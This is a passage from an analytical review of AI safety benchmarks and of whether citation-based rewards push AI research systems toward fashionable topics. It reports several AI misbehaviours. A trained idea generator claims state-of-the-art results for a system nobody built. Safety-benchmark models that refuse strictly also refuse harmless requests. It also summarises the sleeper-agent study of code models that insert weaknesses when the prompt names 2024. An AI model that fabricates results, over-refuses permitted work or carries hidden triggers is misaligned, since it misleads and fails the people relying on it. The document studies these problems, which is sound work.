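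The choice of metric can determine how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always gives 95%. A is perfectly calibrated, but B gets the better Brier score, 0.0925 compared with 0.24 (lower is better). Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

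They recommend that safety researchers report such correlations and concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. One objection from readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, was that newer models tend to be both more capable and more carefully trained for safety, so the correlations may reflect developers' past choices. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could become positive. The team agreed that a benchmark's correlation isn't fixed but called it a practical starting point.

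They also accepted that a benchmark may track capability because it fails to capture the safety problem. This seems likely for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Its creators hoped to use it in experiments on whether people can get true answers from a system that knows more than they do, which a model's own score doesn't measure. So the high correlation with capability shows that GPQA scores are a poor measure of oversight, but not that larger models will solve the oversight problem.

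Later studies support the general concern about what these benchmarks measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. One score for social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities across 134 models. One was strictness in refusing requests, and models that scored well on it also tended to refuse harmless ones.

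In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents, including one in which a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on this test's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Whether the test tracked capability also depended on the metric, since the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 for a metric that counts safe and unsafe records equally but only 0.16 for the share of safe records identified correctly.

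They also found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18 (0.02). Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but that is still small enough that moderate correlations could change with more models.

### Forums and company laboratories

Conference records leave out much of the work on the rarer subjects, so a subject can look almost unstudied even when well-funded teams are working on it. Model organisms, for example, account for only three to five papers in the conference counts, but Anthropic released a study of them, on "sleeper agents", as a preprint in 2024. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

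Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are central to some parts of the safety community, although their review excludes both. Researchers can find interested readers for an unusual idea on these forums within hours, without first persuading three reviewers from another area. The criticism they get there can also be useful, as the discussion of *Safetywashing* shows. NeurIPS accepted that paper for its datasets and benchmarks track, so researchers don't always have to choose between a forum and a conference.

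Forums can also have fashions. Readers vote on posts and can see the totals, so early votes may influence later ones, as they did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with artificial up-votes. Forum readers also tend to share assumptions about which problems matter, so high ratings may not persuade people outside the forum.

Companies can publish safety research without anyone else's approval, but outsiders often can't check it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, out of 9,439 on generative AI. They argue that outside researchers need structured access to data on how people use AI systems after release, probably with legal protection for those who study it. Without it, outsiders can study jailbreaks and interpretability in models that anyone can download, but can't easily study failures that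 appear only in a company's own records.

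## Studies of AI systems that judge, propose and assist research

Researchers now use language models to find references, assess papers and think of projects. The models' preferences could strengthen a fashion even if nobody trained them to seek recognition. Tong and colleagues did train models on recognition, teaching one to predict which of two papers has more citations and another to propose ideas that the first would rate highly.

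### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues collected 2.1 million arXiv papers dated up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date. They kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A paper with 20 citations could form a pair with one that had 12, but not with one that had 15. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and about 10% in computer science.

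They then trained several language models to pick the more cited paper in a pair from the titles, abstracts and publication dates. For each pair, a model writes eight answers, each with reasoning and a choice. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers more likely if their reward is above the average of the eight, so the model learns nothing from a pair if all eight answers are right or all are wrong.

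The test used 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger differences in citations. A model had to choose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, did about as well, scoring 81.6%. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data, the trained judge scored 83.1%.

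The judge also picked the paper with the higher reviewer ratings in 88.5% of 611 pairs of ICLR papers. This test was easy because Tong and colleagues used only papers in the top and bottom 10% of each year's ratings, and the typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The model scored 76.8% before it was trained on citations. The papers were also paired at random rather than by topic, so a bias toward highly rated topics would have raised the score.

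In another test, the judge picked the paper with more online attention, such as news coverage and social media posts, in 86.3% of pairs. Tong and colleagues note that online attention doesn't measure scientific quality. The result suggests that the judge learned, in part, what draws attention to a paper.

### Quality or topic growth?

Pairing papers by subcategory is a form of field normalisation, so it does not control for differences in topic within a field. Machine learning is a single arXiv subcategory, so a paper on test-time scaling can be paired with one on transfer learning. A judge can therefore improve its accuracy by learning which topics are growing.

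To check this, Tong and colleagues built a set of 245 pairs of papers with similar content. The vectors representing the titles and abstracts in each pair had a similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In another 541 pairs, both papers were by the same computer scientist and from the same quarter. On these two sets, training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The judges had therefore learned something besides broad topics and famous authors.

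The same two judges gained less on the controlled pairs than on the main test, where they gained 19.2 and 13.0 points. We would expect this if part of their skill came from recognising topics and authors, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

Papers with similar content can also belong to topics that later grow at very different rates. Two papers from 2020 might both propose ways to generate images, one with a GAN and the other with a diffusion model. Tong and colleagues collected citation counts years later, when diffusion models had become the dominant method. A judge trained on those counts could learn to rate the diffusion paper higher even if it was weaker. A stricter test would pair papers whose topics later grew at the same rate.

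### Ideas rewarded for expected citations

Tong and colleagues next used the 4-billion-parameter judge as a reward model to train an idea generator. They gave the generator 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. For each of these seed papers, it wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compared every idea with the other seven and predicted which would have more citations if both appeared at the same time. The reward for idea i was its win rate,

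rᵢ = (number of comparisons won) / 7.

An idea that beat five of the seven others received a reward of 5/7. The eight rewards always averaged 0.5, because every comparison had one winner and one loser, so the generator gained nothing from having a fashionable seed paper. It could still raise an idea's reward by moving it to a neighbouring topic for which the judge predicted more citations, and its instructions allowed it to change the task, the field or the whole problem. Tong and colleagues measured which ideas won, but not whether training moved the ideas towards busier topics.

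In the final test, three other language models compared an idea from the trained generator with one from the same model before training, and predicted which would be cited more. With 200 new seed papers, the majority predicted more citations for the trained generator's idea 81.5% of the time.

Most of this improvement did not depend on citation data. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with a judge not trained on citations, and that generator's ideas won 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations therefore added only 8.5 of the 31.5 points above an even split. Much of the rest may come from the generator learning what language models generally rate highly.

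Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so their real value is unknown. The judge learned from finished papers, whose abstracts report actual findings. It had no way to check the results claimed in the abstract of a proposed paper, which could be anything, so the generator may have learned to claim stronger results. The three models on the panel predicted citations correctly for 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but they may do worse on proposals.

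All the seed papers were also highly cited, so the experiment shows how a generator develops popular work but not whether it would choose a popular topic over a neglected one.

### Do research agents chase popular topics?

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied agents not trained on citations. They combined five systems for generating ideas with five language models. One system has several agents discuss a proposal, and another runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. Each run started with five related papers and instructions to produce novel ideas. All but the simplest system could search for other papers available at the time. The runs produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, including pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power.

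Tang and Yang measured breadth by turning the ideas into vectors and averaging the distances between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Combining several language models helped only a little, because ideas from different models were still just 0.570 apart.

The ideas were also closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers that cited at least one of those papers (0.410). Part of this gap may come from the choice of human papers, since an author can cite a paper in passing and write about something else.

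Staying close to a starting point is different from chasing hot topics. Tang and Yang identified the most frequent 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of these keywords, while the later human papers covered 36.5%. Agents that were good at chasing hot topics should have covered more.

The ideas also seemed to lie in less cited areas of research. Tang and Yang gave each idea the average citation score of the 20 human papers most similar to it. The ideas averaged 0.387 overall, while the later human papers averaged 0.492 on their own citations. This evidence is weaker because, among human papers, the neighbours' scores correlate only weakly with a paper's own score (0.155). The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the averages for the five systems, from 0.411 to 0.427, are all higher than the overall average. Ideas from GPT-5.4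 had no such disadvantage, although they were the least varied. The other four models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters.

In Tang and Yang's experiment, only 10.5% of the agents' ideas had a research question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. Agents like these would probably stay on the topic of their starting papers, whether it was fashionable or neglected, so the person who chose the papers would largely decide the topic. A reward for recognition might change this, but the experiment did not include one.

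### Which papers do language models cite?

Language models can also influence recognition by recommending papers to cite. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. Many of the references did not exist. The real ones had median citation counts from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 citations for typical papers in these fields.

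This doesn't show how strongly the models prefer famous papers, because Naser's prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work. A librarian given the same prompts would also have answered with highly cited papers. The models also had to answer from memory, and famous papers are easier to remember because texts mention them more often.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, removed most of these influences. They took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, changed the years and hid the citation counts. In each trial, a model received 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and wrote a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten of them.

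If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations, which is more than a tenth because some papers would have been chosen more often by chance. The actual share ranged from 23.3% to 30.2% across 11 models from three companies. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers received no citations, although each appeared in about 30 trials. Under random choice, a paper that appeared in 30 trials would have about a 5 in a million chance of receiving none.

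The models mostly preferred the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was at least 0.65, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. They favored papers about core methods over applied papers. Even the best combination of models left more than half of the excess concentration in place, because mixing models cannot remove a preference they share.

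The preferences persisted when Alemohammad and colleagues had the abstracts reworded, so the models were responding more to meaning than to wording. But a model might still recognise a famous paper from its ideas, so the preferences could come from citation patterns in the training data or from the models' own assessment of what a citable paper looks like. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

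Eight human experts did a similar task for 53 of the trials and showed no clear shared preference. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% under random choice. One person completed 41 of the 53 trials, and the choices in one half of the trials hardly predicted those in the other half. This lack of consistent preferences is strange, since real citations are very unequal. The experts may have found the task too artificial to choose carefully. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people would spread their citations more widely than models do.

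Agreement between models matters whatever its cause. If thousands of authors ask a few similar models what to cite, their citations will concentrate on the same papers even if no author copies another.

### Topics that models score highly

Models that assess papers may also favour some topics. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The scores ran from 1 to 4 and followed the definition of quality in Britain's national research assessment, which covers rigour, originality and significance.

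One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells than to those about patients, students and surveys. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring half of the articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring half. Some such differences remained within individual journals, so variation in quality between journals can't explain them all.

Articles about Covid-19 were among the lowest-scoring groups, even though the subject was very popular with scientists from 2020 to 2023, the period the sample came from. These articles may have been weaker on average, perhaps because people wrote them in a hurry.

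Thelwall had no expert ratings of these articles, so could not tell how far the scores reflected real differences in quality. But the other model, Google's Gemma 3, gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research and lower ones to research on viruses. Both models scored the same articles, so at least one must have been biased towards or against certain topics. A developer who used such scores as a reward would build that bias into the next model.

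### Does using AI narrow science?

Other researchers have studied what happens when scientists use AI. The 2026 *Nature* version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this range, they turned papers into vectors, drew samples, and calculated the distance from the centre of each sample to its most distant paper. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often, which suggests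 that many people were building on one popular result but not on each other's work.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI more on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relationship with how much AI its researchers used. Many machine learning methods need large datasets, and that need could narrow research even if nobody cared about fashion.

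Science as a whole may not have become narrower even if AI papers cover a narrower range, because other scientists may still cover the remaining topics. The measure could also exaggerate the difference. Two abstracts that describe training a neural network share some vocabulary, which may bring their vectors closer even if one is about tumours and the other about earthquakes. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence concerns older methods, such as support vector machines and convolutional networks, and their results for language models are preliminary.

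### AlphaFold and less-studied proteins

AlphaFold2, a single AI system from Google DeepMind, has had the opposite effect in biology. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its genetic sequence. Finding a structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 researchers gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) used this release as a natural experiment. It studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins, 8% of which already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little to what scientists knew about the structures of that 8%, but it added a great deal for the rest. Hill and Stein therefore compared the change in the amount of research on each group. For example, if papers on proteins with an earlier structure rose by 10% and papers on the others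 rose by 32%, the relative increase would be 20% (1.32 / 1.10).

According to Hill and Stein, basic research on proteins without an earlier structure increased by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. The effect was largest towards the end of the period, and the new papers on proteins without an earlier structure were much more likely to cite AlphaFold. The comparison assumes that research on the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Early drug research showed no similar shift in the first three years, though that estimate is imprecise.

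Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change among scientists who determine protein structures by experiment. Before AlphaFold2, the share of their work on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than the earlier trend would predict. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold. This only suggests that AlphaFold contributed, because scientists who had already decided to study an unfamiliar protein had more reason to use AlphaFold. But the change was also concentrated in proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were most reliable, which is easier to explain if the predictions influenced which proteins scientists chose to study.

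### Why the results differ

Sun and colleagues explain with a simple model why some AI tools lead scientists to new subjects and others keep them on familiar ones. A scientist chooses the project with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the discovery, minus the cost. The effect of a tool depends on the ratio

r(z) = (chance of success with the tool) / (chance of success without it),

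where z is a project's distance from existing knowledge. If r rises with distance, the tool helps unfamiliar projects most and draws scientists towards them. If r falls with distance, it draws them back to familiar ones.

Suppose a scientist must choose between a familiar project, which has a 60% chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds, and an unfamiliar one, which has a 10% chance and is worth 3. If we ignore costs, the expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.3, so the scientist chooses the familiar project. A tool that raises the chances to 66% and 30% changes the payoffs to 0.66 and 0.9, so the scientist switches to the unfamiliar project. A tool that raises them to 90% and 11% gives 0.9 and 0.33, which makes the familiar project even more attractive.

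AlphaFold seems to work like the tool that makes the scientist switch. It was trained on known structures but could make useful predictions for many proteins without a known structure, so it supplied information where scientists had the least. A method that needs a large dataset for each new question works more like the other tool, which would fit the concentration on data-rich topics that Hao and colleagues found.

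The studies also made different comparisons, so both results can be true. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, while Hill and Stein compared proteins that gained new information with proteins that gained little. Hao and colleagues also identified AI papers by their titles and abstracts. A biologist who looked up a predicted structure might not mention AI in either, so some research that AlphaFold encouraged may have counted as work without AI.

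Sun and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold also raised the share of papers on understudied human genes, among papers that use knowledge of protein structures, by 29% relative to the 2020 share. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero had found that papers on less-studied genes receive fewer citations. Scientists apparently moved towards these genes anyway, probably because AlphaFold's predictions made the work easier.

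## Would a reward based on recognition push an AI researcher towards crowded topics?

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to choose its own research projects and rewards it for expected citations or review scores. The system might crowd into fashionable topics and neglect important alignment problems. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. Papers of equal quality get more recognition on some topics than on others.
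2. The reward includes this difference.
3. The system can choose its topic.
4. Training is strong enough for a small difference in reward to change the system's choices.
5. Important alignment problems are disproportionately on topics that get less recognition.

### Growing topics and crowded topics

The first premise is most certain for citations, because a topic's growth alone brings its papers more citations. It is less certain for acceptance, because ICLR's higher acceptance rate for emerging topics could be due to better papers.

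The best topic for a researcher seeking citations is about to grow rather than already large. It may still have very few researchers, and its early papers can have a first-mover advantage. An AI researcher rewarded for recognition might therefore avoid crowded topics and start new ones if it could predict which topics would grow.

But a reward model learns from citations that papers have already received. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained one on computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, using citation counts from March 2026. It left out newer papers because they had not had time to collect citations. Such a model can learn which topics grew during those years but not which will grow next. For example, GAN papers from 2017 may have many citations partly because so many researchers were about to start working on GANs. The model could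 keep rewarding GAN ideas after most of those researchers had moved to diffusion models. The delay therefore favours topics that are already crowded or used to be.

The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to 2024 did about as well on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones, so it did not go out of date immediately. But they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, so the test covers at most about 18 months of change.

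A developer could use a quicker signal, such as the rate at which papers receive citations. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, uses this rate, though its developers suspect that it is a flawed proxy. Relying on early citations would also put highly novel papers at a disadvantage.

### Does the reward include topic growth?

Kale and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the results into five levels, with 5 to 15 citations a year counted as "medium" and 15 to 40 as "high". If topic growth doubles a paper's citations from 10 to 20 a year, the paper moves from medium to high without being any better. They warn that Tong's judge may respond to "topic popularity cues", but their own labels adjust only for age.

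Their training method removes much of the problem anyway. They give the generator a fixed research goal, and each training step compares four ideas for that goal. Because all four ideas share the same goal, a fashionable goal brings no advantage, as with Tong's seed papers. Fashion can still affect the choice of method, for instance if the reward model favours a popular kind of neural network. Tong's generator has more freedom because its instructions allow it to change the problem.

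### Which topics do AI systems choose?

Even without a reward for recognition, AI systems tend to choose a narrow range of topics. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had language models write research proposals using only papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. One test, on research about automating research, labelled each proposal and paper with the task it worked on. Across equal numbers of papers and proposals, the human papers covered 200 different tasks, while proposals from a model that chose freely covered only 36.

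The free model covered a narrow range of work, but it was not simply copying the most popular research, since its combinations of task and method accounted for only about a quarter of the human work. Telling the model which tasks and methods were most common, and how common they were, only raised the number of tasks it covered from 36 to 39.

Different models may also make similar choices. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 choices between possible next steps, based on 19 recent machine learning papers. The models often disagreed with the papers' authors, and several models shared some of these preferences. In a small pilot study in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to suggest a project for each of 24 researchers.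 Two pairs of researchers received nearly identical suggestions, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, which Xu, Wang and colleagues describe as a highly cited theme. The other 20 suggestions were distinct.

### How strong is the pull?

Developers usually penalise a system for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Suppose that topic i has a mean reward rᵢ and makes up a share qᵢ of the system's ideas before training. Training then looks for new shares pᵢ that maximise

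Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − b Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new shares are from the old ones, and b is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little more effort to any topic must bring the same net benefit, so rᵢ − b log(pᵢ / qᵢ) is the same for every topic. Rearranging gives

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(rᵢ / b).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result for a language model's possible answers, and the same mathematics applies to topics.

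Suppose a system starts with half its ideas on a crowded topic, where the mean reward is 0.55, and half on a quiet one, where it is 0.50. Training multiplies the odds of choosing the crowded topic by exp(0.05 / b). At b = 0.05, the odds rise from 1 to 2.7, and the crowded topic gets 73% of the ideas. At b = 0.01, the odds rise to 148, and it gets over 99%. Even if the quiet topic had started with 90% of the ideas, the crowded one would end up with 94% at b = 0.01.

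*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalty of this kind keeps every option's share above zero. But at b = 0.01 the quiet topic would get only about one idea in 150. Real training may concentrate ideas even more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model can't represent the ideal mixture exactly, a weak penalty will push the model towards a few outputs that reliably earn the reward.

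Published systems use weak penalties. Tong and colleagues set b to 0.001 for their generator, and Kale and colleagues set it to 0.01. The formula is only a rough guide to these systems, because both rescale the rewards within each group of ideas. It also describes where training would end if it continued long enough, but Tong and colleagues made only one pass through their seed papers.

A generator may also learn easier ways to raise its reward than changing topic. Kale and colleagues published a sample from their trained generator, which proposes a system for detecting faked faces. The proposal includes the claim that the system achieved the best results so far on two datasets, although nobody had built it. The untrained model's sample contains no such claim.

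Neither team measured how training changed the topics of the ideas. To test this directly, researchers could prompt a system for projects across a whole field before and after training, compare the number of ideas on each topic, and repeat the test with a reward that ignores differences between topics.

### Comparing ideas only within a topic

If each idea competes only with others on the same topic, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins, the mean reward is 0.5 on every topic. The factor exp(rᵢ / b) is then the same for all topics and cancels out of the formula, so the topics keep their starting shares however weak the penalty is.

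Dividing each idea's predicted citations by the topic average would also make the means equal, but may not remove the pull completely. A system can learn to write the best-rewarded ideas on each topic, so a topic with more variable rewards has an advantage. Suppose two topics have the same mean reward, but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02. If the rewards are normally distributed and b is 0.05, the more variable topic gets 60% of the ideas. Win rates avoid this when each idea is compared with every other idea on its topic, because the win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every topic.

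Comparing ideas only within a topic gives the system no reason to choose important problems. If only 1% of its ideas concerned a serious danger before training, about 1% still would afterwards.

The reward favours fashionable topics again if the comparison groups are too broad. Suppose that half of each idea's comparisons are with ideas on the other topic, and that ideas on the crowded topic win 60% of these. The mean rewards are then 0.55 for the crowded topic and 0.45 for the quiet one. The difference stays at 0.1 as the crowded topic's share grows, because ideas on both topics are then compared more often with ideas on the crowded one. At b = 0.05, the crowded topic ends up with 88% of the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their field categories are coarse and that finer ones might give better training pairs.

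The choice of starting papers can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer uses only highly cited papers as seeds, and 10% of papers on a growing topic qualify but only 2% on an equally large quiet topic do. The growing topic then supplies 83% of the seeds. Comparing ideas only with others from the same seed can't correct this imbalance. Tang and Yang also found that AI agents mostly stay close to the papers they start with.

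### Crowding as a brake

If crowding makes citations harder to get, it could greatly limit the pull towards crowded topics. Suppose the mean rewards are again 0.55 and 0.50 at equal shares, but a topic's mean reward falls by 0.01 for every ten percentage points its share rises. At b = 0.01, the crowded topic's share then settles at about 71% instead of over 99%.

This works only if the reward responds to crowding. Tong and colleagues' judge compares only two ideas at a time, so it can't account for a thousand copies of the generator proposing similar projects. Crowding would lower the citations the resulting papers receive, but it would not lower the reward until someone retrained the judge on those citations, perhaps years later.

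### Are unpopular ideas worse?

A topic's popularity may also be informative, since researchers often have good reasons for avoiding a problem. Zhong and colleagues argue that AI proposals that resemble no human paper tend to be weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which came from AI. Half of each group had a close counterpart in the other.

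| Average score for expected success, out of 100 | With a counterpart | Without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Human papers | 69.0 | 72.4 |

AI proposals without a counterpart did worse, but human papers without one did slightly better, so the reviewers did not simply dislike unusual ideas. The result suggests that this group of models is bad at finding promising unusual projects, not that such projects are rare. Each average covers only 48 documents, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Because a counterpart had to share specific ideas, a proposal without one could still be on a very popular topic.

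Some pull towards popular work might therefore improve the average project from today's systems, but it would do so by steering them away from unusual projects in general, including valuable ones.

### Are important alignment problems less recognised?

The fifth premise is the weakest as a general claim. Some alignment topics, such as interpretability, are popular at the main conferences, and a reward for recognition could easily draw a system towards them. Topics such as control and scheming have few papers, but this doesn't show that each paper gets little recognition, because a small topic can grow quickly.

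The premise is more plausible for problems that continue to attract few researchers. Other researchers may have no use for a solution, the work may take many years, or the danger may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. Few researchers might cite even an excellent paper on such a problem. The importance of these problems is also hard to establish, so people will disagree about how much is lost when a reward system ignores them.

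### Possible remedies

Developers could change the reward, restrict the choice of topic, or change who judges the ideas. These remedies fix different problems.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ideas within a topic | Extra reward for growing topics | No preference for important problems |
| Assigning topics | The system's freedom to follow a crowd | The people assigning topics may follow one |
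| Expert ratings of importance | No preference for important problems | Experts disagree and may share a fashion |
| Rewarding a varied portfolio | Too many projects on the same topic | Trivial topics also add variety |
| Judges trained on individual researchers | Dependence on one shared taste | Each researcher's own biases |
| Delayed evaluation | Low rewards for work that takes time | Later citations still depend on topic growth |

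Assigning topics has the clearest effect on variety. When Zhong and colleagues gave each agent a topic, the number of tasks in their test rose from 36 to 125. But they assigned topics in proportion to how often they appeared in the literature, with extra weight for recent years, so the assignments favored fashionable topics. A developer could instead assign topics from a list based on expert judgment, such as Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*.

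Assigned directions can also improve results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine AI agents work on the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. In a comparison of just two teams, the team whose agents each received a different starting direction improved faster and reached a higher score. The agents in the other team, which had no assigned directions, soon concentrated on a few methods.

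The best method closed 97% of the gap. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods, and the best of those closed 23%. Another of the agents' leading methods brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model. People had also chosen the problem and defined the score. In later work, Anthropic had its model Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception. Rewarding measured progress avoids the bias towards growing topics, but it favours problems that already have a good measure.

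Expert ratings could reward the system for working on neglected problems. If 1% of its ideas are about such a problem and b is 0.01, an extra reward of 0.046 would raise that share to 50%. Rating errors of that size would shift the share just as much, so the ratings would have to be very reliable.

Judgments of research proposals are not very reliable yet. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), safety researchers scored AI-written proposals. When they first scored them separately, their preferences agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments. It was 77% for a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with large differences in score. The best language model agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs, so replacing the experts with a model would lose much of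 the information. The model agreed with them on 69% of 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which is closer to choosing a topic. The researchers gave overall scores, which mix a problem's importance with the merits of the plan.

To encourage variety, Xu, Wang and colleagues choose projects for a whole community using

score = fit − λ × similarity.

"Fit" is how well a project suits a particular researcher, "similarity" is how closely it resembles the most similar project already chosen, and λ is the weight given to variety. For 95 AI researchers, the rule lowered the average similarity between each project and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608 while keeping 99.9% of the fit, as judged by a language model. The rule was used to select from finished ideas, and no model was trained on it.

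*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome during training by the probability that the system produces it, so common outcomes get less. Without a drift penalty, the system then ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. Two topics with rewards of 0.55 and 0.50 would get shares of 52% and 48%, so a small advantage in recognition would stay small.

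Judges trained on different researchers could spread effort more widely if those researchers have different tastes. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled the preferences of seven quantum computing researchers from 15 comparisons each, and found that some preferred opposite projects in the same pair. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on ratings from two PhD researchers and three language models. A model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. One trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted the two researchers' preferences only 54% and 46% of the time, which suggests that a language model is a poor substitute for an individual researcher's taste.

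Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each researcher. The two PhD researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of an older general model, GPT-4.1, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Personal judges also wouldn't help much if most researchers wanted to work on the same fashionable topic.

Fan and colleagues also tested a form of delayed evaluation. During training, a "teacher" model is given information about what happened after a proposal and uses it to correct the written guidelines of a "student" model, which is given only the proposal and earlier literature. If the student rated a proposal as highly novel based on an unsupported claim, the teacher can change the guidelines to require evidence. How well this resists fashion depends on which later evidence the teacher uses, because a successful replication shows that an idea worked,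 while a high citation count may show only that its topic grew.
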